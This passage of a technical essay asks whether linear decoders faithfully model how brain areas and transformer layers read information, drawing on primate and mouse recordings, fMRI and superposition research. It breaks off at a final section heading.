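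The comparison also tested the inputs to the readout more thoroughly than its form. Every decoder was some version of a weighted sum with a threshold, so the V4 result shows only that a linear readout of V4 failed to match people. Much of what IT represents is computed from V4 activity, so a decoder that could reproduce that processing might match people from V4 as well. The evidence supports a weighted sum of IT activity as sufficient for these tests, but it does not show that a nonlinear readout of IT would do worse.

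Majaj and colleagues had to assume that monkeys and people recognise objects in much the same way, because they compared neurons recorded in monkeys with choices made by people. Later work has recorded from monkeys as they performed recognition tasks. *Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs* (2019), for instance, uses responses from 424 IT sites in such monkeys. But it uses linear decoding to find when the activity supports the monkey's accuracy on each image, rather than to test whether linear readout predicts behaviour. It leaves out images for which decoding never reached that accuracy, although some of these might be evidence against a linear readout.

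The tests also cover a narrow part of vision, which Majaj and colleagues call core object recognition. Each image showed one unobstructed object for 100 milliseconds, which leaves little time for eye movements or deliberation. Majaj and colleagues acknowledge that harder tests with clutter or hidden parts might require more complex codes. They take no position on where the brain would compute the weighted sums, but mention the prefrontal and perirhinal cortex as candidates. They did not record from the neurons that would compute these sums, so the fitted weights are not measurements of synapses.

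### Predicting how recognition changes

Another prediction of a readout with fixed weights is that recognition should change by a calculable amount when IT activity changes. Jia, Hong and DiCarlo (2021) tested this in *Unsupervised changes in core object recognition behavior are predicted by neural plasticity*, using a procedure that earlier experiments had used to change the responses of IT neurons in monkeys.

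The procedure relies on the fact that objects do not normally turn into other objects. Two pictures of faces appeared one after the other, for 100 milliseconds each. The second picture showed the same face at a different size in normal exposure, and a different face at a different size in swapped exposure. People saw up to 1,600 pairs over 1.5 to 2 hours, and tests in between measured how well they could tell the two faces apart. Swapped exposure made them worse at telling the faces apart at the large size used in the pairs, and normal exposure made them better. A third group improved with normal exposure, then got worse with swapped exposure. Performance changed little for other faces, or for the same faces at a small size not used in the pairs.

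To predict these changes, Jia and colleagues simulated a population of IT sites with the same statistics as the 168 that Majaj and colleagues had recorded. They gave it linear decoders that read 260 simulated sites and had learned from 20 images per task, because this matched people's accuracy before the exposure. They then froze the weights and updated only the simulated IT responses. When image B followed image A, the response r to A changed by

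Δr(A) = α[r(B) − r(A)].

This rule makes a site's responses to consecutive images more alike. After swapped exposure, a site that responded more to one face at the large size responds more equally to the two, so the frozen decoder separates them less accurately. The constant α sets the speed of the change. Jia and colleagues fitted it to the earlier monkey recordings and fitted no parameters to the human learning results.

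The model predicted the direction, size and time course of the human changes well, apart from slightly overestimating the effect after the longest exposures. Its predictions were clearly wrong when α was made four times larger or smaller, or when the decoder started out more or less accurate than people. The agreement therefore depended on both the measured rate of plasticity and the match to human accuracy.

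Very easy tests were an exception, because the model predicted large changes in people's scores but the scores barely moved. Jia and colleagues attribute this to lapses, trials on which a person guesses because of inattention or presses the wrong key. Someone who guesses on a tenth of trials can't score above 95 per cent on a two-way choice, however clear the visual signal is, so a drop in the signal's d′ from 5 to 3.5 would barely change their score. The model fitted the easy tests reasonably well with lapses included, but Jia and colleagues added them only after seeing the mismatch. They accept that their data cannot confirm the prediction for easy tests.

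Freezing the weights makes this a harder test than the original comparison, because decoders that relearned their weights after each exposure could have compensated for some of the changes in IT. The frozen decoders' success suggests that the brain's readout of IT changed little within two hours. This evidence is indirect, since Jia and colleagues measured neither IT activity nor its readout in the people who learned. They concede that errors in their assumptions about the two species, the plasticity and the readout could have cancelled out, though they think it more likely that the assumptions are roughly right. They also cite experiments in which suppressing IT activity disrupted recognition. Those results show that the brain uses IT activity, but not whether the readout is a weighted sum.

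### Linear and nonlinear decoders across the mouse cortex

Neither Jia and colleagues nor Majaj and colleagues compared a nonlinear decoder with the linear one. Dinc, Blanco-Pozo and colleagues (2025) did so in *Latent computing by biological neural networks*, using existing recordings from up to eight regions of the mouse cortex. On each trial, a mouse saw a "Go" or a "NoGo" stimulus, waited briefly, and then either licked a spout or refrained. The recordings captured an average of 3,595 neurons over 1,296 correct trials.

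Dinc and colleagues trained decoders to tell Go trials from NoGo trials for each region and each phase of the trial. Two decoders were linear (logistic regression and a linear discriminant) and two were nonlinear (a random forest and a quadratic discriminant). Before training the decoders, the researchers reduced the activity to a few dimensions by partial least squares, which finds weighted sums of the neurons' activity that vary with the label. Ten dimensions or fewer were enough for the best performance. The linear decoders did slightly better with only three dimensions, probably because the nonlinear ones overfitted, but the two kinds performed almost equally well with more.

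Nearly equal covariances could explain this result. Suppose that the activity on "yes" and "no" trials follows normal distributions with means μ₁ and μ₀ and covariance matrices Σ₁ and Σ₀, which describe how widely the neurons' responses vary and how they vary together. The log of the ratio between the two probabilities is then

½ xᵀ(Σ₀⁻¹ − Σ₁⁻¹)x + (Σ₁⁻¹μ₁ − Σ₀⁻¹μ₀)·x + a constant.

If the covariances are equal, the first term vanishes and the best decoder is linear, with weights Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀). If one neuron averages 0 on "no" trials and 1 on "yes" trials, with a standard deviation of 1 on both and equal numbers of each, the best boundary is at 0.5. If the standard deviation on "yes" trials were 3 instead, "yes" would be more likely both above about 1.5 and below about −1.7. A linear decoder has only one boundary for a single neuron, so it would miss one of those ranges.

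Dinc and colleagues take this explanation from an earlier study of the mouse primary visual cortex, which found approximately equal covariances for its two classes. The similar decoder scores in their own study are what one would expect if the covariances were also approximately equal in other regions, but the scores do not establish that they are.

They also offer a theoretical reason to expect linear readout to be enough. They prove that, in a broad class of recurrent networks, a linear readout of the neurons can approximate any differentiable function of the variables that the network computes with, though the network may need one more internal variable for this. In effect, the network does the nonlinear computation itself, so a weighted sum of its neurons' activity is enough to recover the answer. The visual pathway does something similar when it untangles objects. The proof shows that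 such networks can exist, but experiments would have to establish whether the cortex is one of them.

The mouse comparison is a limited test of that idea, because partial least squares discarded most of the activity before the nonlinear decoders received it. The method favours directions that are linearly related to the label, so it could have removed information in a form like the XOR of two neurons. The task also had only two kinds of trial, which are much easier to separate than 64 objects in changing views.

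Dinc and colleagues did not compare the decoders with the mice's mistakes either. They chose correct trials because the stimulus and the response agree on them, so cortical regions could plausibly be communicating trial identity. But on those trials, a decoder that reads the stimulus gives the same answer as one that reads whether the mouse will lick. Trials on which a mouse licked after a NoGo stimulus would distinguish the two and show whether a linear or a nonlinear decoder better predicts what the mouse does.

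## Where does linear readout misdescribe the brain?

Weighted sums of IT activity predict people's pattern of mistakes on simple recognition tests, but this does not make them a good model of readout in every area or for every task. In *Beyond linear regression*, Ivanova and colleagues raise two objections to linear decoders. A decoder can score too low if the brain area applies nonlinear operations that the decoder lacks, and the same decoder can also score too high if it combines signals that no part of the brain receives together.

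### Neurons with nonlinear branches

In the linear-readout argument, a neuron computes a single weighted sum of its inputs and then applies a threshold. But cortical neurons receive most of their input on dendrites, branching fibres that carry signals to the cell body, and inputs to one branch can interact before they combine with inputs from other branches. Poskanzer and Anzellotti (2022), in *Functional coordinates*, give this interaction as one of two reasons critics consider linear models biologically implausible. The other is that many tasks people perform require nonlinear transformations.

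A toy neuron shows what branches can add. Suppose that each branch has two inputs and its own threshold, and signals the cell body only when both inputs are active. The neuron fires when any branch sends a signal. With two branches, it computes

(x₁ and x₂) or (x₃ and x₄).

The neuron fires for the patterns 1100 and 0011 but not for 1010 and 0101. No linear decoder can do this because, as with XOR, the scores of the first two patterns have the same sum as those of the last two, whatever the weights. With four branches, one for each pair of neighbours, the neuron could solve the earlier problem of the ring of light-sensitive cells by itself. That problem required four detectors and a fifth neuron when each neuron could only form a weighted sum.

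If real neurons work like this, a single cell can directly read a feature that a linear decoder misses. But a branch can detect a combination only if the right inputs reach it. A neuron with 10,000 inputs has about 50 million possible input pairs and far fewer branches, so a decoder that could use every pair would be too flexible a model of the cell. The toy neuron also doesn't show how much real neurons gain from their branches in any particular task.

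### From inferior temporal to perirhinal cortex

Even if every neuron computed only a weighted sum with a threshold, a linear decoder could underestimate what the next brain area extracts, because an area contains many neurons and can apply more than one step. In *Signals in inferotemporal and perirhinal cortex suggest an “untangling” of visual target information*, Pagan, Urban and colleagues (2013) compared IT with the perirhinal cortex, which receives input from it, by recording from both areas while monkeys looked for a target picture in a sequence. Each sequence showed the target as a cue, then distractors, then the target again. The monkeys had to keep their eyes still until the target reappeared and then look at a response dot.

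The monkey looked for one of four target pictures, and the screen showed one of the same four, which gave 16 combinations: four matches and 12 distractors. A decoder had to tell matches from distractors, and knowing only the picture on the screen or only the target was not enough. The problem resembles the XOR of two bits, in which neither bit is informative by itself.

Pagan and colleagues found similar amounts of total information about the task in inferotemporal cortex (IT) and perirhinal cortex, but a linear decoder could read more of it from perirhinal cortex. The information also arrived earlier in IT, as one would expect if perirhinal cortex received it from IT and changed its format. *Neural Quadratic Discriminant Analysis* (Pagan, Simoncelli and Rust, 2016) describes the comparison in more detail. For each area, they combined 164 neurons from different recording sessions and counted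 spikes from 50 to 220 milliseconds after a picture appeared, before the monkey moved its eyes. A linear decoder on perirhinal activity did about as well as a nonlinear maximum likelihood decoder, which picks the answer that makes the observed spikes most probable, did on IT activity. A linear decoder on IT activity did significantly worse than either.

Their first model of the change in format combined pairs of IT neurons into pairs of perirhinal neurons. It relied on IT neurons whose responses were correlated differently on matches and on distractors. An extreme case with two pictures shows why this helps. Let v be 1 when picture 1 is on the screen and −1 when picture 2 is, and let t be 1 when picture 1 is the target and −1 when picture 2 is.

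| On screen | Target | v | t | v + t | (v + t)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture 1 | Picture 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Picture 2 | Picture 2 | −1 | −1 | −2 | 4 |
| Picture 1 | Picture 2 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Picture 2 | Picture 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The two responses rise and fall together on matches and move in opposite directions on distractors. Their sum varies only on matches, but it averages 0 in both cases, so no threshold on it can separate matches from distractors. Squaring the sum turns the difference in variance into a difference in mean, which a linear decoder can read.

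The 2016 model extends the idea to the whole population. It starts from the best decoder for two normal distributions with unequal covariances, the same kind of decoder that could have outperformed a linear one in the mouse cortex. Pagan and colleagues rewrite it as

f(r) = Σᵢ λᵢ(eᵢ·r)² + m·r + k.

Here r is the vector of IT responses. Each eᵢ is a set of weights on the IT neurons, chosen so that the variance of the weighted sum differs between matches and distractors, and λᵢ is the weight of that sum's square in the decision. The term m·r is a linear readout, and k is a constant. One layer of squaring neurons followed by one more weighted sum can therefore compute the whole function.

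The quadratic decoder did significantly better on IT activity than a linear one (p = 0.022), nearly as well as the maximum likelihood decoder, and about as well as a linear decoder did on perirhinal activity. Other nonlinear models did worse, even though Pagan and colleagues allowed a separate nonlinearity for each weighted sum. A version with 164 random sets of weights was on average no better than the linear decoder, and 1,000 sets helped only a little. Weights that followed the largest variations in IT activity also failed, because those variations mostly reflect which picture is on the screen, not whether it is the target. The quadratic decoder also reproduced a drop in purely visual signal from IT to perirhinal cortex, although it was not fitted to do so.

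Neurons would also need a way to learn such weights. Pagan and colleagues describe a rule that strengthens a synapse when its input and the neuron's output are active together on a match trial, and weakens it when they are active together on a distractor trial. In a simulation based on the IT data, the rule approached the performance of the full quadratic decoder after about 1,000 trials. The rule requires a signal indicating whether the trial was a match or a distractor, which Pagan and colleagues suggest the brain could infer from the monkey's choice and whether a reward followed.

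Ordinary neurons could do all of this without the extra nonlinearity that dendritic branches might provide. In the two-picture example, one neuron could fire when v + t is above 1, another could fire when it is below −1, and a third could add their outputs to report a match. The linear decoder on IT falls short because it models all of perirhinal cortex as a single neuron.

The size of the shortfall is uncertain. The quadratic decoder worked on new trials of the combinations it had learned from but did not generalise well to new combinations. Pagan and colleagues think this is probably because there were only 16 combinations. The decoder was flexible and could have learned the answer to each combination separately, so its success is better evidence that IT distinguishes the combinations than that IT holds one general match signal in a quadratic form. Pagan and colleagues also caution that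 the model may not work equally well for recognising many different objects.

Roth and Rust (2018), in *Inferotemporal cortex multiplexes behaviorally-relevant target match signals and visual representations*, had monkeys search for objects that varied in position, size and background. They found a linearly separable match signal in IT that reflected the monkeys' confusions. A linear probe on IT can therefore find part of the match signal but underestimate how much of it perirhinal cortex can extract.

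### Inferring the readout from an animal's choices

Comparing two areas shows that the second could extract more than a linear decoder does, but it doesn't show which information guides the animal's behaviour. *Revealing nonlinear neural decoding by analyzing choices* (Yang, Walker and colleagues, 2021) presents a way to test this with recordings from only one area. The test applies to tasks with nuisance variables, which are properties of the stimulus that change neural activity but are irrelevant to the task.

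Their simplest example is a model neuron that responds linearly to an edge. If the edge has a certain orientation, the response might be 1 when the light side is on the left and −1 when it is on the right. Let g(s) be the response to orientation s with the light side on the left, let ν be 1 or −1 depending on the side, and let ε be noise with variance σ². The response is

r = νg(s) + ε.

If both values of ν are equally common, the average response is 0 for every orientation, so a linear readout of this neuron can't estimate orientation. But the average of r² is g(s)² + σ², which depends on orientation. Squaring the response therefore recovers some information about orientation, and a standard model of complex cells in V1 includes this squaring step.

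If an experiment showed only edges with the light side on the left, the average response would change with orientation, and a linear decoder would appear to be enough. Similarly, Yang and colleagues point out that a weighted sum can pick up small changes in facial expression while the pose stays fixed, but that varying the pose moves the information into more complex patterns of activity. They complain that many experiments leave out nuisance variables to simplify the analysis, even though removing the effects of those variables is much of what the visual system has to do.

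To study the readout, they start from the choice correlation, the correlation between a neuron's response and the animal's estimate of the stimulus, ŝ, while the relevant stimulus s stays fixed:

C_k = Corr(r_k, ŝ | s).

Suppose that the animal makes the best possible linear use of its neurons. The theory then predicts

C_k = d′_k / d′,

where d′_k measures how well neuron k alone distinguishes the stimuli and d′ measures how well the animal does. A neuron with a d′ of 0.3 in an animal with a d′ of 1.5 should have a choice correlation of 0.2. Yang and colleagues extend the formula to nonlinear readout by replacing the neuron's response with a nonlinear function of the activity, such as the square of one response or the product of two. In their simulations, a linear readout produced choice correlations for single neurons but not for products, and a quadratic readout did the reverse. The test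 therefore distinguishes the two without requiring a recording of every relevant neuron.

Yang and colleagues argue that the nonlinear correlations can be large enough to measure, even though a thousand neurons have 500,500 squares and products. If each of these contributed independent information, each would have almost no relationship with the choice. But they argue that cortical activity is highly redundant, because the cortex gets its information from a far smaller number of sensory neurons. Many squares and products then vary together, so each can have a substantial correlation with the choice.

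They tested the prediction on recordings from V1 in two monkeys. A grating appeared on each trial, and the monkey had to decide whether its orientation came from a narrow or a wide distribution. The best strategy is to choose "wide" when the squared difference between the orientation and the average is large enough. Because a linear decoder can read orientation from V1, a good decoder for this task should be quadratic in V1 activity.

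Yang and colleagues found some linear information about the category in V1 and removed its influence from the responses before calculating their squares and products. The squares and products still held information about both the category and the monkey's choice. The more informative ones were also more closely related to the choice, as the theory predicts.

| Function of V1 activity | Monkey 1 | Monkey 2 |
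|---|---|---|
| Single responses | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Squares of single responses | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Products of two responses | 0.53 | 0.72 |

The slope between predicted and measured values estimates how efficiently the brain reads the activity, with 1 meaning optimal use. It was 0.75 for monkey 1 and 0.96 for monkey 2. Monkey 2 chose correctly 76 per cent of the time and an ideal observer of the stimulus 82 per cent, so monkey 2 probably lost most of the information before it reached the recorded neurons. Monkey 1 seems to have also lost information after them.

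The relationship for squares and products depended on the variation in orientation. When Yang and colleagues combined neurons' responses from trials with the same category and choice but different orientations, the correlations for squares and products fell to between 0.04 and 0.11. When they matched the orientations and scrambled only the internal noise, the relationship stayed the same. An experiment that repeated a few fixed gratings might therefore have missed the nonlinear code.

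The results are good evidence against a purely linear path from V1 to the choice in this task, but they do not show where the nonlinear step occurs. Several stages lie between V1 and an eye movement, and each could consist of ordinary threshold neurons. The correlations also do not show that the monkeys relied on the recorded cells. Orientation varied within each category and affected both V1 activity and the choice, so an area that carried orientation without influencing the decision might have produced a similar pattern. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that choice-related activity can reflect other neurons, and that feedback can make a poor readout look optimal. They expect their test to work for tasks of modest complexity but not for object recognition, where the nonlinear functions are too complicated.

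### Signals that only the experimenter can read

A linear decoder may read orientation from functional MRI by using a signal other than the activity of V1's orientation columns. Kamitani and Tong expected their voxels to retain slight biases from these columns. But V1 also contains a map of the visual field, and each part of the map may respond slightly more to lines that point towards the centre of gaze. Ivanova and colleagues cite this radial bias as a separate signal that the decoder can use.

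A simplified calculation shows how little the decoder needs. Suppose that a voxel represents a place at angle φ around the centre of gaze, and that its response to a grating of orientation θ is

y(φ) = b + a cos 2(θ − φ),

where b is the average response and a is the size of the bias. Comparing voxels from four parts of the map gives

y(0°) − y(90°) = 2a cos 2θ and y(45°) − y(135°) = 2a sin 2θ,

which together determine the orientation, although the voxels contain no trace of the columns. The bias can be small if there are enough voxels. Suppose that a is a tenth of the standard deviation of each voxel's noise and that the noise is independent. A linear decoder with 100 voxels for places to the right of the centre of gaze and 100 for places above it would then tell horizontal from vertical gratings 92 per cent of the time.

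Kamitani and Tong's control experiment still shows that their decoder depended on processing in the brain, but it is unclear which processing. A neuron that reads a small patch of V1 could use the columns but couldn't compare distant parts of the map, while the decoder might rely only on such comparisons. If so, its accuracy could overestimate or underestimate how well the neuron could read orientation.

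Decoders for electroencephalography (EEG) and magnetoencephalography (MEG) are even less like anything a brain region could implement. These methods record electrical and magnetic signals outside the head, and researchers often train a decoder on sensors from all over it. Ivanova and colleagues point out that no brain region could read out information from the whole brain in this way. Such a decoder could combine weak signals from distant areas, or use one area to cancel noise in another, as in the earlier example of two voxels with shared noise. It can still show that the brain distinguishes two kinds of stimulus and when it begins to do so. But its success doesn't show that any part of the brain could use the distinction, even if the decoder is linear.

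Recording from a single area removes this problem but not the problem of dense weights. In the earlier example, a decoder that pooled 10,000 weakly informative units was right far more often than a reader limited to 100 of them. Researchers often fit decoders with ridge regression, which can encourage such pooling because it penalizes the sum of the squared weights. If 100 neurons have identical responses, a decoder can put a weight of 1 on one of them or 0.01 on each and produce the same output. The sum of squares is 1 in the first case and 0.01 in the second, so ridge regression spreads the weight across all 100. This spread comes from the penalty and is not evidence about the brain's readout.

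Ivanova and colleagues suggest limiting how many neurons the decoder can use, but this requires recordings of individual cells. A single voxel, EEG sensor or MEG sensor already pools signals from many neurons.

### Linear readout as a first approximation

A defender of linear readout could accept most of these objections and still use a linear decoder with tighter limits, such as one that reads only some of the neurons in a single area. *Single-exposure visual memory judgments are reflected in inferotemporal cortex* (Meyer and Rust, 2018) provides some support for this approach. Neurons in inferotemporal cortex (IT) tend to respond less to a picture when it appears again, so the brain might use the total number of spikes to judge whether a picture is familiar. Meyer and Rust recorded from IT while two monkeys performed a memory task in which they saw each picture only once before being tested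 on it. A weighted linear readout predicted the monkeys' rates of forgetting and reaction times better than the total spike count, but only when it combined the most sensitive neurons.

The spike count is itself a linear readout, with the same weight on every neuron. The comparison shows that one linear rule can predict behaviour much less well than another, so calling a readout linear is not specific enough. It also suggests that choosing the right neurons can matter a great deal even when the readout is linear. Similar evidence comes from the 100 or so IT sites that were enough to match people's order of difficulty on recognition tests, and from earlier recordings from the vestibular system, which senses balance and movement. According to Yang and colleagues, the choice correlations in the vestibular system are consistent with near-optimal linear readout.

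There is also a mathematical reason to expect a linear approximation to work in some experiments. If a readout f is smooth, then for activations close to a reference point x₀,

f(x₀ + δ) ≈ f(x₀) + ∇f(x₀)·δ,

which is a weighted sum of the changes δ plus a constant. A task that requires fine distinctions between similar stimuli, with everything else held constant, may therefore reveal little of the nonlinearity. The approximation fails when stimuli with the same answer produce very different activations, as with edges whose light side switches from left to right. It should work better in an area such as IT, where earlier processing has already untangled objects from many of their nuisance variables. But perirhinal cortex seems to extract more about target matches than a linear decoder can find in IT, so a linear approximation can be good for one feature and poor for another in the same area.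 Ivanova and colleagues add that readout may differ between brain regions, which is one reason why they would rather compare decoders by their complexity than divide them into linear and nonlinear.

Brain imaging studies have not settled how often the approximation holds. Poskanzer and Anzellotti analysed functional MRI scans of 14 people watching *Forrest Gump*. They used linear and nonlinear functions to predict activity in other voxels from average activity in the fusiform face area, a region that responds strongly to faces. They found significant nonlinear relationships with several regions, including V5, which is involved in seeing motion. They recommend adding nonlinear terms to the linear one instead of replacing it, so that researchers can see how much each contributes. Ivanova and colleagues, however, cite a study of people at rest in which linear models described the relationships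 between regions best, though they also cite evidence that contradicts it.

Even consistent results of this kind would be hard to interpret, because averaging over many neurons can hide their nonlinearity. Suppose 100 neurons receive the same input x, which ranges from 0 to 1, and their thresholds are evenly spaced over that range. Each neuron switches abruptly from silent to active at its threshold, but the number of active neurons is about 100x, so a voxel containing all of them would appear to respond linearly to the input.

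## Does the next layer of an artificial network read linearly?

Physiologists have to infer how one brain area reads another, but anyone with a copy of an artificial network can list every operation that follows a given layer and check whether it is linear. In *Probing Artificial Neural Networks*, Ivanova and colleagues raise the objection that most of the transformations between a language model's layers are nonlinear, so a linear probe does not faithfully represent what happens downstream. They still consider linear readout a reasonable stand-in for usability in many studies, but they want researchers who measure usability to explain precisely why they limit their probes as they do.

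Whether the objection succeeds depends on which component counts as the reader. A transformer layer contains several components that read the activations, and some of them compute weighted sums.

### The steps of a transformer layer

A transformer keeps one residual-stream vector, h, for each token (a word or part of a word) in the text. A typical layer has two parts, attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Each part computes an output from the stream and adds it back to the stream. The addition is linear, so any nonlinearity must come from how each part computes its output.

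In most current models, each part begins by normalising the stream. The standard version, layer normalisation, computes

x = γ ⊙ (h − mean(h)) / σ(h) + β,

where mean(h) and σ(h) are the mean and standard deviation of the numbers in h, γ and β are vectors that the model learned in training, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Only the division by σ(h) is nonlinear, and it divides the whole vector by a single number. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, prove that a feature with a fixed direction before this step also has a fixed direction after it. The exception is a feature that raises every entry equally, because subtracting the mean removes it.

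Normalisation also removes the size of the vector. With γ = 1 and β = 0, the vectors (2, −2, 0, 0) and (6, −6, 0, 0) both become about (1.4, −1.4, 0, 0). A linear probe on h can separate them with a threshold of 4 on the first entry, but the layer can't, because its attention and MLP receive the same x for both. A probe meant to model the next component should therefore read x, not h. A later layer might still recover the difference if something first adds (0, 0, 2, −2) to the stream, because the two vectors then point in different directions and remain different after normalisation.

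An attention head moves information between positions. It first computes a score for how strongly position i should draw on position j:

sᵢⱼ = (W_Q xᵢ)·(W_K xⱼ) / √d_head.

The matrices W_Q and W_K each reduce a vector to d_head numbers, called a query and a key respectively. Both reductions are linear, but the score multiplies the query by the key. For a fixed xᵢ, the score is a weighted sum of the entries of xⱼ, with weights that depend on xᵢ. A linear probe has the same weights for every input, so it cannot reproduce the score. If the query is 1 or −1 depending on which of two pictures is the target, and the key is 1 or −1 depending on which picture is on the screen, their product is 1 on a match and −1 otherwise. An attention head can therefore detect a match with one multiplication, which no linear decoder could do in the example based on the monkeys' search task.

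The head then converts its scores into attention weights with a softmax:

aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ),

where the sum covers all the positions on which position i may draw. This makes each weight depend on the competition. A position with a score of 2 gets a weight of 0.88 if there is one other position with a score of 0, but only 0.42 if there are ten. A probe that reads position j alone can't predict how much of its content the head will move.

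The content itself follows a simpler path. The head's output at position i is

oᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ W_O W_V xⱼ.

Once the attention weights are fixed, a head's output is linear in the activations. According to the matrix sizes in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), W_V reduces the residual stream to d_head numbers and W_O expands them again, so the product W_O W_V can preserve at most d_head independent directions, which is the low-rank limit described earlier. The attention weights set how strongly a feature arrives, and W_O W_V sets the direction in which it arrives (Saurez et al.). If a head spreads its attention evenly over ten positions and only one of them carries the feature, the feature arrives at a tenth of its strength.

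A linear path can transform information as well as copy it. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) describes research by Geva and colleagues suggesting that this path can read in a country and write out its capital. A matrix could do this by mapping the direction for each country to the direction for its capital.

The MLP acts on one position at a time. Its basic form is

MLP(x) = W₂ φ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂,

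where φ is a nonlinear function, such as ReLU, that the MLP applies to each number separately. Each row w of W₁ belongs to one hidden neuron, and that neuron's input is w·x + b, the same form as a linear probe's score. The neuron's output is not linear in x, and neither is the MLP's, which combines the outputs of many neurons. Two ReLU neurons were enough to compute the XOR of two bits in the earlier worked case.

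Many recent models use a gated MLP, which multiplies two linear reads:

MLP(x) = W₂ [φ(W₁x) ⊙ W₃x].

A common choice for φ is φ(z) = z/(1 + e^(−z)), which satisfies φ(z) − φ(−z) = z. If one hidden neuron computes φ(w·x)(v·x) and another computes φ(−w·x)(v·x), the first minus the second is exactly (w·x)(v·x). When v = w, this is the square of a weighted sum. A single gated MLP could therefore use two hidden neurons per square to compute the weighted squares in the quadratic decoder that Pagan and colleagues applied to IT activity.

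After the last layer, the model normalises the stream once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which has one row u for each possible next token. The results, called logits, pass through a softmax to become probabilities. Lee and colleagues show what this implies for a choice between two tokens, A and B:

log [P(A)/P(B)] = u_A·x − u_B·x = (u_A − u_B)·x.

The model's log odds for token A over token B are exactly those of a logistic probe with weights u_A − u_B and no constant. If the logits for "queen" and "king" are 5 and 3, the odds of "queen" over "king" are e², or about 7.4 to 1. This match does not generally extend to groups of tokens. The probability that the next token is a feminine noun depends on a sum of many exponentials, so its log odds are not generally a weighted sum of the activations.

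### The inner-product reply

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives a reason to expect linear features despite these nonlinear steps. It calls a representation linear if each feature has its own direction and the activations are the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. The features themselves may be very complicated functions of the input. Such features are "linearly accessible" because a typical neuron first takes the inner product of its weights and the activations. If a feature has direction d and its strength rises by α, the input to a neuron with weights w changes by α(w·d), whatever other features are present. The neuron can therefore respond to the feature in a single step, which it could not do if the feature were represented nonlinearly.

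They also argue that layers naturally produce features whose strength varies along a direction, because a neuron whose weights match a pattern fires more strongly the better the input fits that pattern. They add that separate directions may help a network to generalise, because what it learns about a feature in one context can carry over to others.

This reply concerns single neurons and the objection concerns whole layers, so both can be true. The two sides could still disagree about whether networks often store features in forms that a whole layer can extract but a single neuron cannot. Elhage and colleagues accept that a network could do this by using several layers, but they say their intuition is that such forms are generally inefficient.

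Converting a nonlinearly represented feature into a linear one may take little computation in some cases. For example, one MLP can compute the XOR of two features with a couple of hidden neurons and write the result to the stream in its own direction. Other neurons in the same MLP cannot use the result, so it is delayed by one layer, which may matter little in a model with dozens of layers. More complicated nonlinear forms would require more neurons or more layers, so the inner-product reply is stronger for them.

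The choice of directions also affects what a neuron can do with the features. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, distinguishes composition from superposition, two ideas that researchers often combine. According to Anthropic's summary of the note, they differ in which functions a linear readout can compute. Suppose a network represents animals with one direction for "large" and another for "striped". A neuron can respond to animals that are both, but not to those that are exactly one of the two. If each of the four combinations had its own direction, a neuron could respond to any selection of them. The network would then need more directions, and what it learned about large striped animals would not automatically apply to large plain ones.

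### Having a direction and being readable

A linear probe may be unable to read a feature perfectly even when the feature has its own direction. Elhage and colleagues showed that a network can represent more features than it has dimensions if the features are sparse (rarely active). They call this superposition. In one of their toy models, five features share two dimensions, and their directions point to the corners of a pentagon. These directions are not at right angles, so each feature interferes with the others.

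Number the corners 1 to 5 in order, and let each active feature have a strength of 1. A probe for feature 1 that uses that feature's own direction gives these scores:

| Active features | Is feature 1 active? | Score along direction 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | no | 0 |
| 1 | yes | 1 |
| 2 | no | 0.31 |
| 2 and 5 | no | 0.62 |
| 1 and 3 | yes | 0.19 |
| 1 and 4 | yes | 0.19 |

If only one feature is ever active, a threshold of 0.5 works perfectly. If two can be active together, no threshold works, because the score for features 2 and 5 is higher than the score for features 1 and 3. Changing the probe's direction does not help, because the average of the activations for "1 and 3" and "1 and 4" lies on the line between the activations for "none" and "2 and 5", so no straight boundary can separate the first two cases from the other two.

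In this example, the features map linearly to activations, but recovering them requires a nonlinear map. A linear probe would still make few mistakes if the features are sparse. If each feature is active independently on 1 per cent of inputs, features 2 and 5 are both active on only 1 input in 10,000. A network can also use its nonlinearities to filter out some of the weaker interference.

Olah revisited the definition in a 2024 note for Anthropic, where he proposed calling a representation linear if features combine by addition and become more intense by scaling. This allows a single feature to occupy several dimensions. He also considered requiring features to be "almost linearly readable", so that a linear function recovers a feature's intensity apart from some noise. He was unsure how to formalise this or whether it belonged in the definition. Readability is the property that matters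 for probing, because a linear probe has to recover the feature from the activations. Researchers also do not know whether features generally have directions, a common assumption that Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 "isn't known to be true".

### Which parts of a network a linear probe can model

A linear probe has the same form as some of a transformer's readers and not others.

| Reader | Same form as a linear probe? | Reason or condition |
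|---|---|---|
| The input to one MLP neuron | Yes | The probe must read the normalised activations |
| One number that a head reads through W_V | Yes | The probe may use only directions that W_V preserves |
| The final choice between two tokens | Yes | The probe must read the last layer after normalisation |
| A whole MLP | No | It combines many neurons after a nonlinearity |
| An attention pattern | No | It multiplies reads from two positions and compares many positions |
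| All the remaining layers | No | They repeat these nonlinear steps and move information between positions |

In the first three cases, the probe and the reader have the same form but not necessarily the same weights, because the probe's weights come from fitting it to labels and the neuron's come from training the whole network. A successful probe therefore shows that a neuron in that position could read the feature, as a successful linear decoder does for the brain. In an artificial network, researchers can also check the actual neurons by computing the inner product of each row of W₁ with the direction in which the activations change with the feature. If every product is zero, none of those neurons receives the feature as a linear signal, however well the probe performs.

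The case of the remaining layers is more complicated, because each layer adds to the residual stream instead of replacing it. The stream at the end of the network is

h_final = h + Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ,

where h is the stream at the layer under study and each Δ is the output of a later layer. The unembedding therefore reads h directly, as one term in a sum, and the contribution of that term to every logit is linear apart from the final normalisation. The logit lens, a popular interpretability method, applies the unembedding matrix to earlier activations in this way. Saurez and colleagues cite it as evidence that these activations already resemble predictions of the next token.

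But the later outputs Δ₁ to Δₙ are nonlinear functions of h. A feature might have no direct effect on the logits and still determine which earlier word an attention head in the next layer attends to. A linear probe at an early layer can model the direct path to the output, but not everything the rest of the network does with the feature.

### Does the architecture force features to be linear?

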